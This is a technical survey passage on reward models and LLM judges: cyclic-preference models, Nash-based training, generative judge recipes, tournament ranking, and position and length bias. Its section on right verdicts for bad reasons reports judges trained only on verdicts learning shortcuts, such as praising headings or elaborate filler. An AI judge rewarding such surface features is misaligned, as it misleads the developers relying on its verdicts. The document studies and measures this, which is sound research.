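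The General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represents cycles while reading each response only once. It replaces the classifier's single score with a vector. In the simplest version, each response has two coordinates, x and y, and the log-odds that i beats j are:

s(i over j) = xᵢ·yⱼ − yᵢ·xⱼ

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so the model is exactly symmetric. If y is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the vectors have length 1, they lie on a circle, and s is the sine of the angle from i to j. Placing a at 0°, b at 120° and c at 240° produces a cycle:

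- a over b: sin 120° = 0.87
- b over c: sin 120° = 0.87
- c over a: sin 120° = 0.87

Each response beats the next with probability σ(0.87) = 0.70. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends the construction to a cycle of any length by spacing the responses evenly around the circle. The full model takes a weighted sum of the results from several such planes, with weights that it computes from the prompt. With enough planes, it can represent any consistent set of pairwise probabilities for a fixed list of responses.

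The General Preference Model reads each response separately, so comparing ten responses takes ten passes through the language model and a little arithmetic. A pairwise model must read 45 pairs, or 90 if it reads each pair in both orders. However, the General Preference Model can't compare the texts of two responses directly.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the best 2-billion-parameter version of the model averaged 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for a Bradley-Terry classifier. At 8 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, with averages of 91.9% and 90.6%. The model's ability to express cycles probably doesn't explain either lead, because the benchmark mostly tests isolated pairs. On four small datasets made of cycles, the model reached 100% accuracy, while the classifier reached between 50% and 63%. The classifier could not have exceeded 67%, because any set of scores gets at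 least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong.

### The best policy when preferences cycle

When each response has a score, the best policy is the one with the highest average score, ignoring the KL penalty. When preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another, so "best policy" needs a different definition. Munos and colleagues define a policy's win rate against an opponent as the average probability that its response beats the opponent's. In their method, Nash learning from human feedback, they look for the policy whose lowest win rate across all opponents is highest.

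That worst win rate can't exceed one half, because an opponent can copy the policy. A theorem in game theory guarantees that some policy reaches one half, so no other policy beats it on average. Such a policy is called a Nash equilibrium. In the two-thirds cycle, a policy that always answers a wins only a third of the time against one that always answers c. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that response every time.

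Munos and colleagues show how the two goals diverge using an example with three groups of people. The first group always prefers a to b, the second b to c and the third c to a, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. Groups of equal size produce the two-thirds cycle. If the first group instead makes up 31.3% of people and the other two 34.3% each, a Bradley-Terry model gives b a slightly higher score than a or c. A policy that only maximises the score then always answers b, even though 66% of people would choose a over b. The Nash policy answers a and b 34.3% of the time each and c 31.3%. A strong KL penalty would also keep the score-maximising policy from always answering b.

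Maximizing average score and maximizing win rate can favor different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, if a policy can't produce its best response every time. For example, suppose one policy always scores 1, while another scores 10 on a fifth of its responses and 0 on the rest. The second has a higher average score (2 versus 1), but the first wins 58% of comparisons between them.

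In training, the policy and an opponent each write a response to the same prompt, and the policy's reward is its probability of winning minus one half, with a KL penalty. If the opponent is the policy itself, training can circle around the equilibrium, as when players of rock-paper-scissors keep switching to whatever beats the last move. The average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, but using it means storing many large models. Munos and colleagues therefore use an opponent that mixes the current policy with its starting model. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that the penalty moves the equilibrium away from what people prefer. They periodically replace the model used in the penalty with the latest policy,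 so that the successive equilibria approach the equilibrium of the game without the penalty.

In a summarization experiment, a large language model chose the best Nash-trained policy's summaries over an ordinary RLHF policy's in 60% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution against concluding from this that their method is better, because the two policies were trained against different reward models, which may have differed in quality.

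### Real cycles or noisy labels

Cycles could be common in pooled data because combining groups can create them even when, as with the three groups here, no individual has cyclic preferences. For this reason, Wang and colleagues argue that transitivity (if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c) may hold for individuals but often fails for populations. One person can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose three responses have ratings of (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) for honesty, helpfulness and style. Someone who always chooses the response that wins on more criteria will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) also reports widespread cycles in real datasets of matches and preferences.

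But random errors also create cycles. Suppose three responses have a true order and each of the three comparisons has an independent chance p of being mislabeled. The labels then form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). At the error rate of about 16% estimated earlier for OpenAI's labelers, 13% of triples would appear cyclic even if no real cycle existed. Completely random labels would give 25%. A flexible model can learn these accidental cycles, whereas a scoring model has to average them out.

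Telling the two apart requires many people to compare the same three pairs, which ordinary preference datasets don't provide. The General Preference Model's perfect result doesn't help, because the researchers built the cycles by changing the criterion between pairs. For example, a might beat b on honesty, b might beat c on helpfulness, and c might beat a on honesty.

Results from trained policies are also hard to attribute to a preference model's ability to represent cycles. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a General Preference Model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with those of a reference model, the policy had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. But they also normalised each plane's advantages separately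 and added a controller to limit over-optimization, so the gain may have little to do with cycles. With two older training methods, the General Preference Model gave lower length-corrected win rates than Bradley-Terry. For a developer with one label per pair, direct comparison of the texts is a better reason to choose a pairwise model than the ability to represent cycles.

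## Training a generative judge

A pairwise preference model usually needs a new head, but a generative judge can compare the same two responses using the language model's existing output layer.

### The answer-only judge

An answer-only judge needs a prompt template, a verdict token for each possible answer, and labelled examples. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) adapts the MT-Bench prompt for such a judge. The template tells the model to act as an impartial judge, lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy and depth, and warns against favouring a response for its position or length. It then gives the user's question and both responses, each enclosed in markers, and asks for "A" or "B". The researchers removed the original prompt's tie option and its request for an explanation.

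The label for each example is the token the judge should output next, so training is ordinary next-token prediction at one position:

loss = −log P(correct verdict token)

The output layer gives every token a raw value called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. After some training, nearly all the probability falls on the two verdict tokens, so P("A") is approximately σ(z_A − z_B), where z_A and z_B are their logits. The loss therefore has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but uses the difference between two logits instead of two scores. If the logits are 2.3 for "A" and 1.2 for "B", the probability of "A" is about 0.75.

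This probability serves as the judge's confidence. Training pushes it towards the share of labelers who prefer A, but it may no longer match the judge's accuracy on responses unlike the training data.

The judge can also read one response and answer "Yes" or "No", as in the generative verifiers of Zhang and colleagues. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained such a judge and used log P("Yes") − log P("No") as the score, which is zero when the two answers are equally likely.

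Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a letter with and without a leading space. A developer has to train on the token that follows the template and later read that same token.

### The same base model with a linear head

An answer-only judge is closer to a sequence classifier than the word "generative" suggests. The output layer holds a list of weights u for every token and multiplies it by the internal state h to get that token's logit. Turning logits into probabilities divides both answers by the same total, which cancels in the difference:

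log P("Yes") − log P("No") = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

The difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits is a weighted sum of the internal state, as is the output of a linear head. A new head's weights start at random, while the judge's weights, u_Yes − u_No, come from pretraining and already separate texts that "Yes" would naturally follow from texts that "No" would. The judge also reads an instruction, so its internal state already relates to the question it has to answer.

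Using the output layer instead of a linear head adds very little computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the output layer performs about 525 million multiplications, while a linear head performs 4,096. Reading a 500-token text takes several trillion, so the output layer adds about 0.01%. The instructions in the template usually add more than that.

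Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry classifier and an answer-only judge of helpfulness from the same 70-billion-parameter model, on the same prompts and responses. Training each took 30 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and resists the influence of style, the judge scored 79.9% and the classifier 78.5%. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the judge scored 71.4% and the classifier 68.9%. The judge was trained on yes-or-no labels of helpfulness and the classifier on preferences, so the output layer may not explain the whole gap.

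The older experiments by Mahan and colleagues suggest that the pretrained layer matters more on unfamiliar data. They trained a classifier, a PairRM-style model and an answer-only judge from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After training on 61,000 pairs of general instructions, all three matched held-out labels 73 to 74% of the time, but the judge did better than the other two on RewardBench, which they had not trained on. When the training pairs covered mathematics, code and logic instead, all three reached about 94% on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench's reasoning pairs the judge scored 70.8% and the classifier did worse than chance.

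A pretrained model still needs training to be a good judge. Before training, the answer-only judge agreed with the general-instruction labels 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, its majority verdict across 32 samples agreed with the labels 68% of the time.

### Collecting reasoning and filtering it

Preference datasets contain verdicts but rarely the reasoning that a reasoning judge has to write. Mahan and colleagues generated it with a 2022 method called STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner:

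1. Prompt the judge to compare the two responses in writing and end with a verdict.
2. Sample an output for each labeled pair.
3. Keep the outputs whose verdict matches the label.
4. Fine-tune the judge on these outputs, then repeat with new pairs.

After this training, the judge agreed with held-out labels 67.4% of the time, no better than before. The filter is weak because there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that guesses will pass the filter half the time, and its worthless reasoning then goes into the training data.

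The discarded outputs turned out to be useful. For each comparison, the researchers paired an output that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict, and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β · [log ρ(right output) − log ρ(wrong output)])

Here ρ is the probability of the output under the judge divided by its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as right outputs become more probable relative to wrong ones. Training with this loss raised agreement to 73.9%, level with the classifier.

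A developer can also distil the reasoning, which means training the judge on reasoning from another model. A judge trained only on GPT-4's reasoning did badly, with 62.6% agreement on held-out pairs. Using GPT-4's reasoning for only the first of three rounds, and the judge's own filtered reasoning after that, gave 71.7%. In another variant, a model was given the correct verdict and had to explain it. Judges trained on these explanations did well on held-out pairs, but their RewardBench accuracy fell from 76% to 69% over three rounds. The researchers suspect that the distilled reasoning was too unlike what the judge would write itself, so its reasoning on new tasks drifted from what it had been trained on.

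The generative verifiers from the same year also learned to write reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, but only for mathematics. Mahan and colleagues note that this training relied on full reference solutions, which open-ended questions don't have.

The DPO-trained judge scored 81.9% on RewardBench by majority vote over 32 samples, but 78.5% with one sample. The answer-only judge scored 78.9%, so voting accounts for the DPO-trained judge's lead. Reasoning made a larger difference after training on mathematics, code and logic. The reasoning judge then scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, 16 points above the answer-only judge, while voting typically added only about five points.

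### Rewarding a correct verdict

By 2025, researchers were training reasoning judges mainly by reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. For each labeled pair, the judge samples a group of outputs, and each output gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. If six of eight outputs are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives the right outputs an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. The update applies to every token, including the reasoning. If the verdicts in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, so the method needs a starting model that can already judge some of the pairs correctly.

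This removes the need for written reasoning to imitate, and the judge always practises on its own text. Three well-known judges from 2025 use rewards based on the verdict. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge from Liu and colleagues that can score several responses together, and RM-R1 both write their own criteria for the prompt at hand before they grade the responses. J1 trains one model on pairwise and pointwise judging together. Song and colleagues collected their published results, in percent:

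| Model | Training examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 237,000 | – | – | 86.0 | 62.3 |
| Classifier from the DeepSeek-GRM team, 27B | 237,000 | – | – | 81.7 | 67.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 73,000 | 83.9 | 78.4 | 90.9 | – |
| J1, 32B | 22,000 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 93.6 | 71.8 |

PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) combines human preferences from a public chatbot site with pairs with checkable answers. DeepSeek-GRM scored higher than its classifier counterpart on RewardBench but lower on PPE, so reasoning did not help on every benchmark. J1 scored highest on three of the four benchmarks with the fewest training examples, although it started from a different base model. The JudgeBench figures depend heavily on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues measured 66.0% for RM-R1 when they counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right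 response in both orders.

In a controlled comparison, Song and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry classifier and a pairwise reasoning judge from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs. The classifier averaged 71.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the judge averaged 77.7%. On eight MI300X processors, training the classifier took 21 hours, while training the generative judge RM-R1 from the same base model took 60 hours.

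### Scoring one response from preference pairs

Training a pointwise reasoning judge directly would require a correct score for every response, but most datasets record only which of two responses is better. IRPM (Song et al.) avoids the need for correct scores by comparing the scores the judge gives to the two responses in a preference pair.

The prompt lists six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and safety, and explains what each range of scores from 0.0 to 10.0 means. The judge sees only one response at a time. For each preference pair, it samples four critiques and scores for the preferred response and four for the rejected one. An output about the preferred response earns +1 if its score is above the rejected response's mean score, and −1 otherwise. An output about the rejected response earns +1 if its score is below the preferred response's mean score. An output in the wrong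 format loses 0.5.

Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 5, with a mean of 6.5, and the rejected one gets 6, 5, 7 and 4, with a mean of 5.5. For the preferred response, the 5 gets a reward of −1 because it is below 5.5, and the other three scores get +1. For the rejected response, only the 7 gets −1, because it is above 6.5. GRPO computes advantages within each group of four, so training makes the two critiques with a reward of −1 less probable.

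If labelers rated the preferred response as much better, IRPM also requires a margin of one point. The thresholds in the example become 6.5 for the preferred response and 5.5 for the rejected one, and half the outputs on each side earn −1. These margins raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's average on RM-Bench and JudgeBench by 1.1 points. Leaving out pairs with only a slight preference raised it by 2.2 points.

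Training collapsed when the researchers tried a more obvious reward, the Bradley-Terry probability σ(preferred score − rejected score), averaged over all combinations. This reward keeps growing as the gap between the scores widens, even when every score is already in the right order. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in reward still produce large updates, and the scores spread towards the ends of the scale. A reward of +1 or −1 stops growing once the score passes the threshold.

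IRPM used the same base model and data as the classifier and pairwise judge above and averaged 77.1%, so judging the responses separately instead of in pairs lowered the average by only 0.6 points. Training the 8-billion-parameter judge to output only a score, without a critique, lowered its average from 74.0% to 71.6%.

IRPM doesn't fully solve the problem of the arbitrary constant for each prompt, because its rewards also depend only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Only the written scale and its limits of 0 and 10 tie a score of 7 on one prompt to a 7 on another, so a developer who wants a fixed threshold should check it against human ratings on several kinds of prompt.

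### Judging by a stated principle

In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues replaced the question of which response is better with whether a single response satisfies a specific principle, such as "clarity of expression". The judge reads the conversation and the principle and answers yes or no. Because each label applies to a single response, the score has a fixed zero, as it does for a sequence classifier trained with the classification loss.

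The researchers took their labels from HelpSteer3, a dataset for which more than 7,000 people compared responses and wrote short explanations. IRPM's preference pairs also come from HelpSteer3. The language model DeepSeek-V3 read each explanation and listed the principles it mentioned, whether the response satisfied each one, and the words in the explanation that supported each answer. For example, a complaint that code lacked comments became a "no" for inline comments. The researchers discarded principles that had no supporting words or that the response only partly satisfied. They then kept a principle only if everyone who reviewed the response had raised a similar one. This last filter cut the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority view agreed with the extracted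 answer 89% of the time.

A developer can change the principle in the prompt without retraining the judge. To measure the benefit, the researchers compared choosing a principle for each benchmark category, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics, with using "accuracy of information" for every category. They also trained a judge on the single principle of helpfulness.

| Judge or classifier, all from the same 70B model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
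|---|---|---|
| Many principles in training, one chosen per category in testing | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Many principles in training, one fixed principle in testing | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| One fixed principle in training and testing | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Bradley-Terry classifier | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Choosing the principle by category added 1.7 points on RM-Bench and 5.4 on JudgeBench, or about 19 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs. The principle for JudgeBench's reasoning puzzles was "ethical compliance", which doesn't describe what makes a solution to a puzzle correct, so the researchers may have chosen principles partly by their benchmark scores. If they did, a developer with a new task should expect a smaller gain.

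A separate benchmark tests whether reward models can follow a principle. It has 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other doesn't. The judge scored 91.6%. The Bradley-Terry classifier, which can't take the principle as input, scored 89.5%, getting about ten fewer pairs right. Responses that are better in one respect are usually better overall, so a general score gets most of these pairs right. Stating the principle should matter more when criteria conflict, for example when a developer wants brief answers but labelers tended to prefer long ones.

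Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning version from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning. It reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, but only 83.8% on the principle benchmark, below every answer-only judge and classifier they tested. They suggest that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness when the principle concerns something else.

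### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A reward for the verdict doesn't depend on the reasoning behind it. A judge that picks the better response because it has more headings gets the same reward as one that finds an error in the other response. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often judges reach the right verdict for reasons that people wouldn't give.

One of their examples is a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called "Tips". Human reviewers preferred response B because A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they noted that B omitted a required idea. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 identified three of the reviewers' four points, while o3-mini identified none and instead praised B's emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

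The researchers measure what they call *rationale consistency*, the average share of human reasons that a judge's own list of reasons covers. GPT-5 splits each human explanation into separate, concrete reasons, and the judge lists five of its own. Another language model then matches the two lists, using each reason at most once so that one vague remark can't match several human points. The best of the 19 language models they tested reached only about 40%. Changing the matching model made little difference to the scores.

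The same researchers then used the human reasons in training. Their reward is:

reward = average precision of the reasons × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Average precision is higher when matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of the judge's reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided by four, the number of human reasons, which gives 0.42. If the matches were in fourth and fifth place, it would be 0.16.

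With this reward, a judge based on Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench. The same judge scored 84.9% and 75.7% when rewarded for the verdict alone. A 14-billion-parameter judge gained 3.1 and 9.1 points on the same benchmarks. Policies trained against the larger judge also improved, scoring 69.1% instead of 62.0% on the creative-writing part of the Arena Hard benchmark.

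Training on the verdict alone made the reasoning worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, consistency rose to 37.2% and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The improvement was much smaller on creative writing, where different people had written the reasons. Consistency there fell from 23.9% to 16.8% with the verdict reward and rose to 25.3% with the combined reward.

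The gain in accuracy may not come entirely from better reasons. When every verdict in a group is right, the verdict reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the combined reward still ranks the outputs, so the judge learns from more of its data. Rationale consistency also counts only the reasons that people wrote down, so a judge gets no credit for finding a real error they missed. The researchers call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to an AI system hiding its goals during training, and their results show shortcuts, which don't require hidden goals.

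### Data, compute and stronger models

The table compares what the recipes need. The H100 figures come from *RLBFF* and the MI300X figures from Song and colleagues. Both are in hours of a single processor, so only figures for the same processor type are comparable.

| Recipe | Labels | Training compute | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classifier | Preference pairs | 240 H100-hours (70B), 168 MI300X-hours (32B) | None |
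| Answer-only judge, one criterion | Yes/no labels or preference pairs | 240 H100-hours (70B) | None |
| Answer-only judge, many principles | Written human feedback | 192 H100-hours (70B) | One to extract principles |
| Reasoning judge, many principles | Written human feedback | 4,096 H100-hours (32B) | One to extract principles |
| Pairwise reasoning judge, verdict reward | Preference pairs | 480 MI300X-hours (32B) | None |
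| IRPM | Preference pairs | 656 MI300X-hours (32B) | None |
| Reasoning judge, verdict and reasons | Preference pairs with written human reasons | Verdict-reward training plus a matching step for every output | One to split the reasons |

Recipes that list no stronger model still depend on a capable base model. Qwen3-32B averaged 73.8% across four benchmarks before IRPM training and 77.2% after it, so the base model already had most of the judge's ability. Human-written reasons are the hardest input to replace. The best language models matched only about 40% of them, so the 2026 researchers doubt that generated reasons can replace them. RM-NLHF also needs human text because it rewards a critique for its similarity to a human one.

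### Faults in a judge's output

A classifier always returns a number, but a judge can produce text with no usable verdict. It may not follow the required format, or it may reach the length limit before giving a verdict. Dropping these failures makes the judge look more accurate than it is, so a developer should count them separately and check whether they are more common for long responses.

Reading token probabilities has a similar problem. For *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues used software that returns only the 20 most probable tokens, and they assigned a score of −50 when "Yes" or "No" was not among them. One such score can leave the other responses in a GRPO group with nearly equal advantages. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and −50, the first three responses get advantages of +0.62, +0.58 and +0.53.

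The verdict can also contradict the reasoning. In the rationale consistency experiments, when training rewarded only the reasons and not the verdict, the judge's verdicts stopped following from its reasoning. A developer can test for this by removing the verdict and having another model infer it from the reasoning. Song and colleagues had GPT-5 infer scores from 2,000 of IRPM's critiques, and the inferred scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual scores. A high correlation shows that the critiques and scores agree, but the judge could still have chosen each score first and written the critique to fit.

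Pointwise judges often give many responses the same few scores. IRPM's 32-billion-parameter judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs, even though its scale allows decimals. Averaging two sampled scores per response reduced the ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced them to 0.5%. The problem is often worse on real policy outputs than on a benchmark, because responses from one policy to one prompt tend to be similar in quality. A histogram of the scores on those outputs shows the problem quickly.

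## Ranking candidate responses and measuring accuracy

To rank responses with a sequence classifier, a developer scores each one and sorts them by score. A pointwise generative judge works the same way, but the developer has to break ties by drawing more samples or choosing at random. Pairwise models output only comparisons, so the developer must choose which pairs to compare and how to combine the results.

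### Procedures and their call counts

The most thorough method compares every pair and ranks the responses by their number of wins. Several shortcuts need fewer comparisons:

- Merge sort combines short ranked lists into longer ones. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, it can put A above C without comparing them.
- A knockout pairs off the responses, keeps the winners and repeats until one is left. It finds a winner but not a full ranking.
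- Double elimination drops a response only after its second loss.
- A Swiss tournament pairs responses with similar records in each round, and the best record after log₂ n rounds wins.

| Procedure | Calls | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response | n | 8 | 64 |
| Compare all pairs | n(n − 1) ÷ 2 | 28 | 2,016 |
| Merge sort | at most n·log₂ n − n + 1 | 17 | 321 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 63 |
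| Double elimination | 2(n − 1) or one more | 14–15 | 126–127 |
| Swiss tournament | (n ÷ 2)·log₂ n | 12 | 192 |

Judging both orders doubles every figure except those in the first row.

A judge that reads several responses together, such as DeepSeek-GRM, can score all eight in one call, but a response's position among the eight can then bias its score. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had a language model score research papers in groups of five. A paper's position in the prompt affected its score even though they randomized the order.

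### What the shortcuts lose

If every verdict were right, all these procedures would pick the same winner. Suppose instead that the best of eight responses beats each of the others 90% of the time, the other seven are equally good, and errors are independent. In a knockout, the best response must win three matches in a row, which happens 73% of the time. With 64 responses, it must win six in a row, which happens 53% of the time. If the judge compares all pairs of the eight, the best response can lose once and still usually have the most wins, so it comes first about 86% of the time. Like a knockout, merge sort is sensitive to errors, because it never rechecks a verdict, so one wrong verdict can move a response several places.

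*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) measured the loss on a chess task in which a model had to complete the last move of a game legally. GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each of 300 problems, and GPT-5-mini compared them in pairs, in both orders, on five aspects such as logical soundness. The answer that won on more aspects won the match.

| Selection method | Problems solved (%) |
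|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 57.3 |
| Knockout | 70.0 |
| Swiss tournament | 70.3 |
| Double elimination | 72.3 |
| All pairs, most wins | 75.7 |
| Perfect selection | 80.0 |

In the remaining 20% of problems, none of the eight answers was correct. The knockout therefore achieved 56% of the possible improvement, and comparing all pairs achieved 81%. Guan and Du recommend the knockout because it captures most of the benefit with a quarter of the comparisons, but it got 17 fewer problems right out of 300 than comparing all pairs did. Five random redraws of the bracket gave results between 68.7% and 71.3%, so an unlucky draw doesn't explain the difference. Double elimination wasn't reliably better than a knockout. It did slightly worse with GPT-5.2's answers when the task was to find the best move instead of a legal one.

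### A cycle among four responses

Suppose a judge compares four responses, with ten votes per pair, five in each order:

| Pair | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8–2 | A |
| B and C | 7–3 | B |
| C and A | 6–4 | C |
| A and D | 9–1 | A |
| B and D | 9–1 | B |
| C and D | 8–2 | C |

A, B and C each have two wins and D has none, so counting wins leaves a three-way tie for first place. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so any ranking must contradict at least one verdict.

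A knockout hides the problem, because it always produces a winner. Here the winner depends entirely on the draw:

- If A meets B and C meets D, then A and C advance, and C wins.
- If A meets C and B meets D, then C and B advance, and B wins.
- If A meets D and B meets C, then A and B advance, and A wins.

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), which uses the rule to combine rankings from several language models, describes an equivalent procedure. It removes the set of verdicts with the smallest total weight that leaves no cycle, and then reads off the ranking. The weight of a verdict is its margin in votes. In the example, removing any one of the three verdicts in the cycle is enough:

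| Ranking | Verdict overridden | Votes contradicted, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C over A (6–4) | 15 |
| C, A, B, D | B over C (7–3) | 17 |
| B, C, A, D | A over B (8–2) | 19 |

The rule ranks the responses A, B, C, D, even though C narrowly beat A. This ranking conflicts with the six votes for C over A and with nine minority votes in the other five pairs.

The rule depends on the strength of each verdict. With a single verdict per pair, every verdict has the same weight and the three rankings tie again. A developer can get unequal weights from the judge's token probabilities or by sampling its verdict repeatedly. If the preferences really are cyclic, there is no true ranking, and the rule gives only the least bad one.

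Four responses have only 24 possible rankings and eight have 40,320, so a computer can check them all. Checking every ranking soon becomes impossible as the group grows. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best Kemeny ranking unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A faster alternative is to add up each response's votes. In the example A has 21, B 18, C 17 and D 4, which gives the same ranking. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes also gives this order, because every pair has the same number of comparisons. Ranking by vote totals can give a different order from the Kemeny ranking, since a response can gain many votes by beating a weak rival heavily.

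### How often judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of two older OpenAI models on AlpacaEval. For each instruction, they had the judge compare three language models' responses in pairs, and they averaged its preferences over both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of triples were cyclic when the three models differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% were cyclic when the models were close in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21 to 23% of triples were cyclic in every condition, not far below the 25% that random verdicts would produce.

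Newer judges still produce cycles. Guan and Du found that 2 to 11% of triples were cyclic for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the aspect being judged. A group of eight responses contains 56 triples, so a developer who compares all pairs should expect one to six cyclic triples in a typical group.

Position bias causes some of the cycles. Xu and colleagues found far more cycles where swapping the responses changed at least one of the three verdicts, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles where swapping changed none of them. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17 to 44% fewer cycles than choosing one order at random, while with GPT-3.5-Turbo it produced slightly more. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Letting it declare ties increased both.

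Cycles also make another shortcut less reliable: comparing every response with one fixed reference response, which takes only n comparisons. AlpacaEval ranks language models this way. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a fixed opponent, using each model as the opponent in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever opponent was used. Comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with a public leaderboard of human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The average gain was small even though individual ranks had varied a lot with the choice of opponent.

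### Position bias and the swap test

The swap test runs a judge on each pair of responses in both orders. A developer should record how often the verdict changes and how often the first response wins, because neither figure is enough alone. If a judge picks whichever response comes first on half the pairs and whichever comes second on the other half, the first response wins 50% of the time even though the verdicts depend on the order.

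The direction of a judge's position bias can change with the responses it compares. When Guan and Du gave GPT-5-mini pairs of solutions to problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, it chose the first solution 35% of the time for solutions by GPT-5.2 and 68% of the time for solutions by Qwen3-8B. A correction measured on one policy's responses could therefore make the bias worse on another's. Guan and Du instead had the model judge every pair in both orders and settled conflicting verdicts at random.

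### Length bias and what comparisons cannot reveal

Every design can have length bias, a tendency to favour longer responses regardless of quality. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured it in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, using two sequence classifiers they trained from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same loss. Only the training data differed, with one classifier learning from English preferences and the other from preferences in 13 other languages. When both responses were concise, each classifier picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the researchers replaced the incorrect response with a longer version, accuracy fell to 78% for the multilingual classifier and 60% for the English one.

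LLM judges can have a stronger bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, but added elaborate, empty text to one answer in each pair. It chose the elaborate answer every time. Obvious filler made it favour the other answer, so the bias was towards apparent substance rather than length.

An obvious remedy is to estimate the bias from the judge's own comparisons and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that this can't work without further information. They model the log-odds that the judge prefers response a, shown first, to response b as:

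(quality of a + c · length of a) − (quality of b + c · length of b) + κ

Here c is the length bias and κ is the advantage of being first. Suppose a short response has length 0 and quality 2.0, a long one has length 1 and quality 1.5, and c is 1. The judge treats the long response as if it had a quality of 2.5, so it usually picks the worse response. Now suppose instead that c is 0 and the long response has a quality of 2.5. Every outcome of a comparison has the same probability as before, so the two cases can't be distinguished from comparisons alone, however many are collected.

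Position bias is different because the same pair can appear in both orders, and the change in the log-odds reveals κ.

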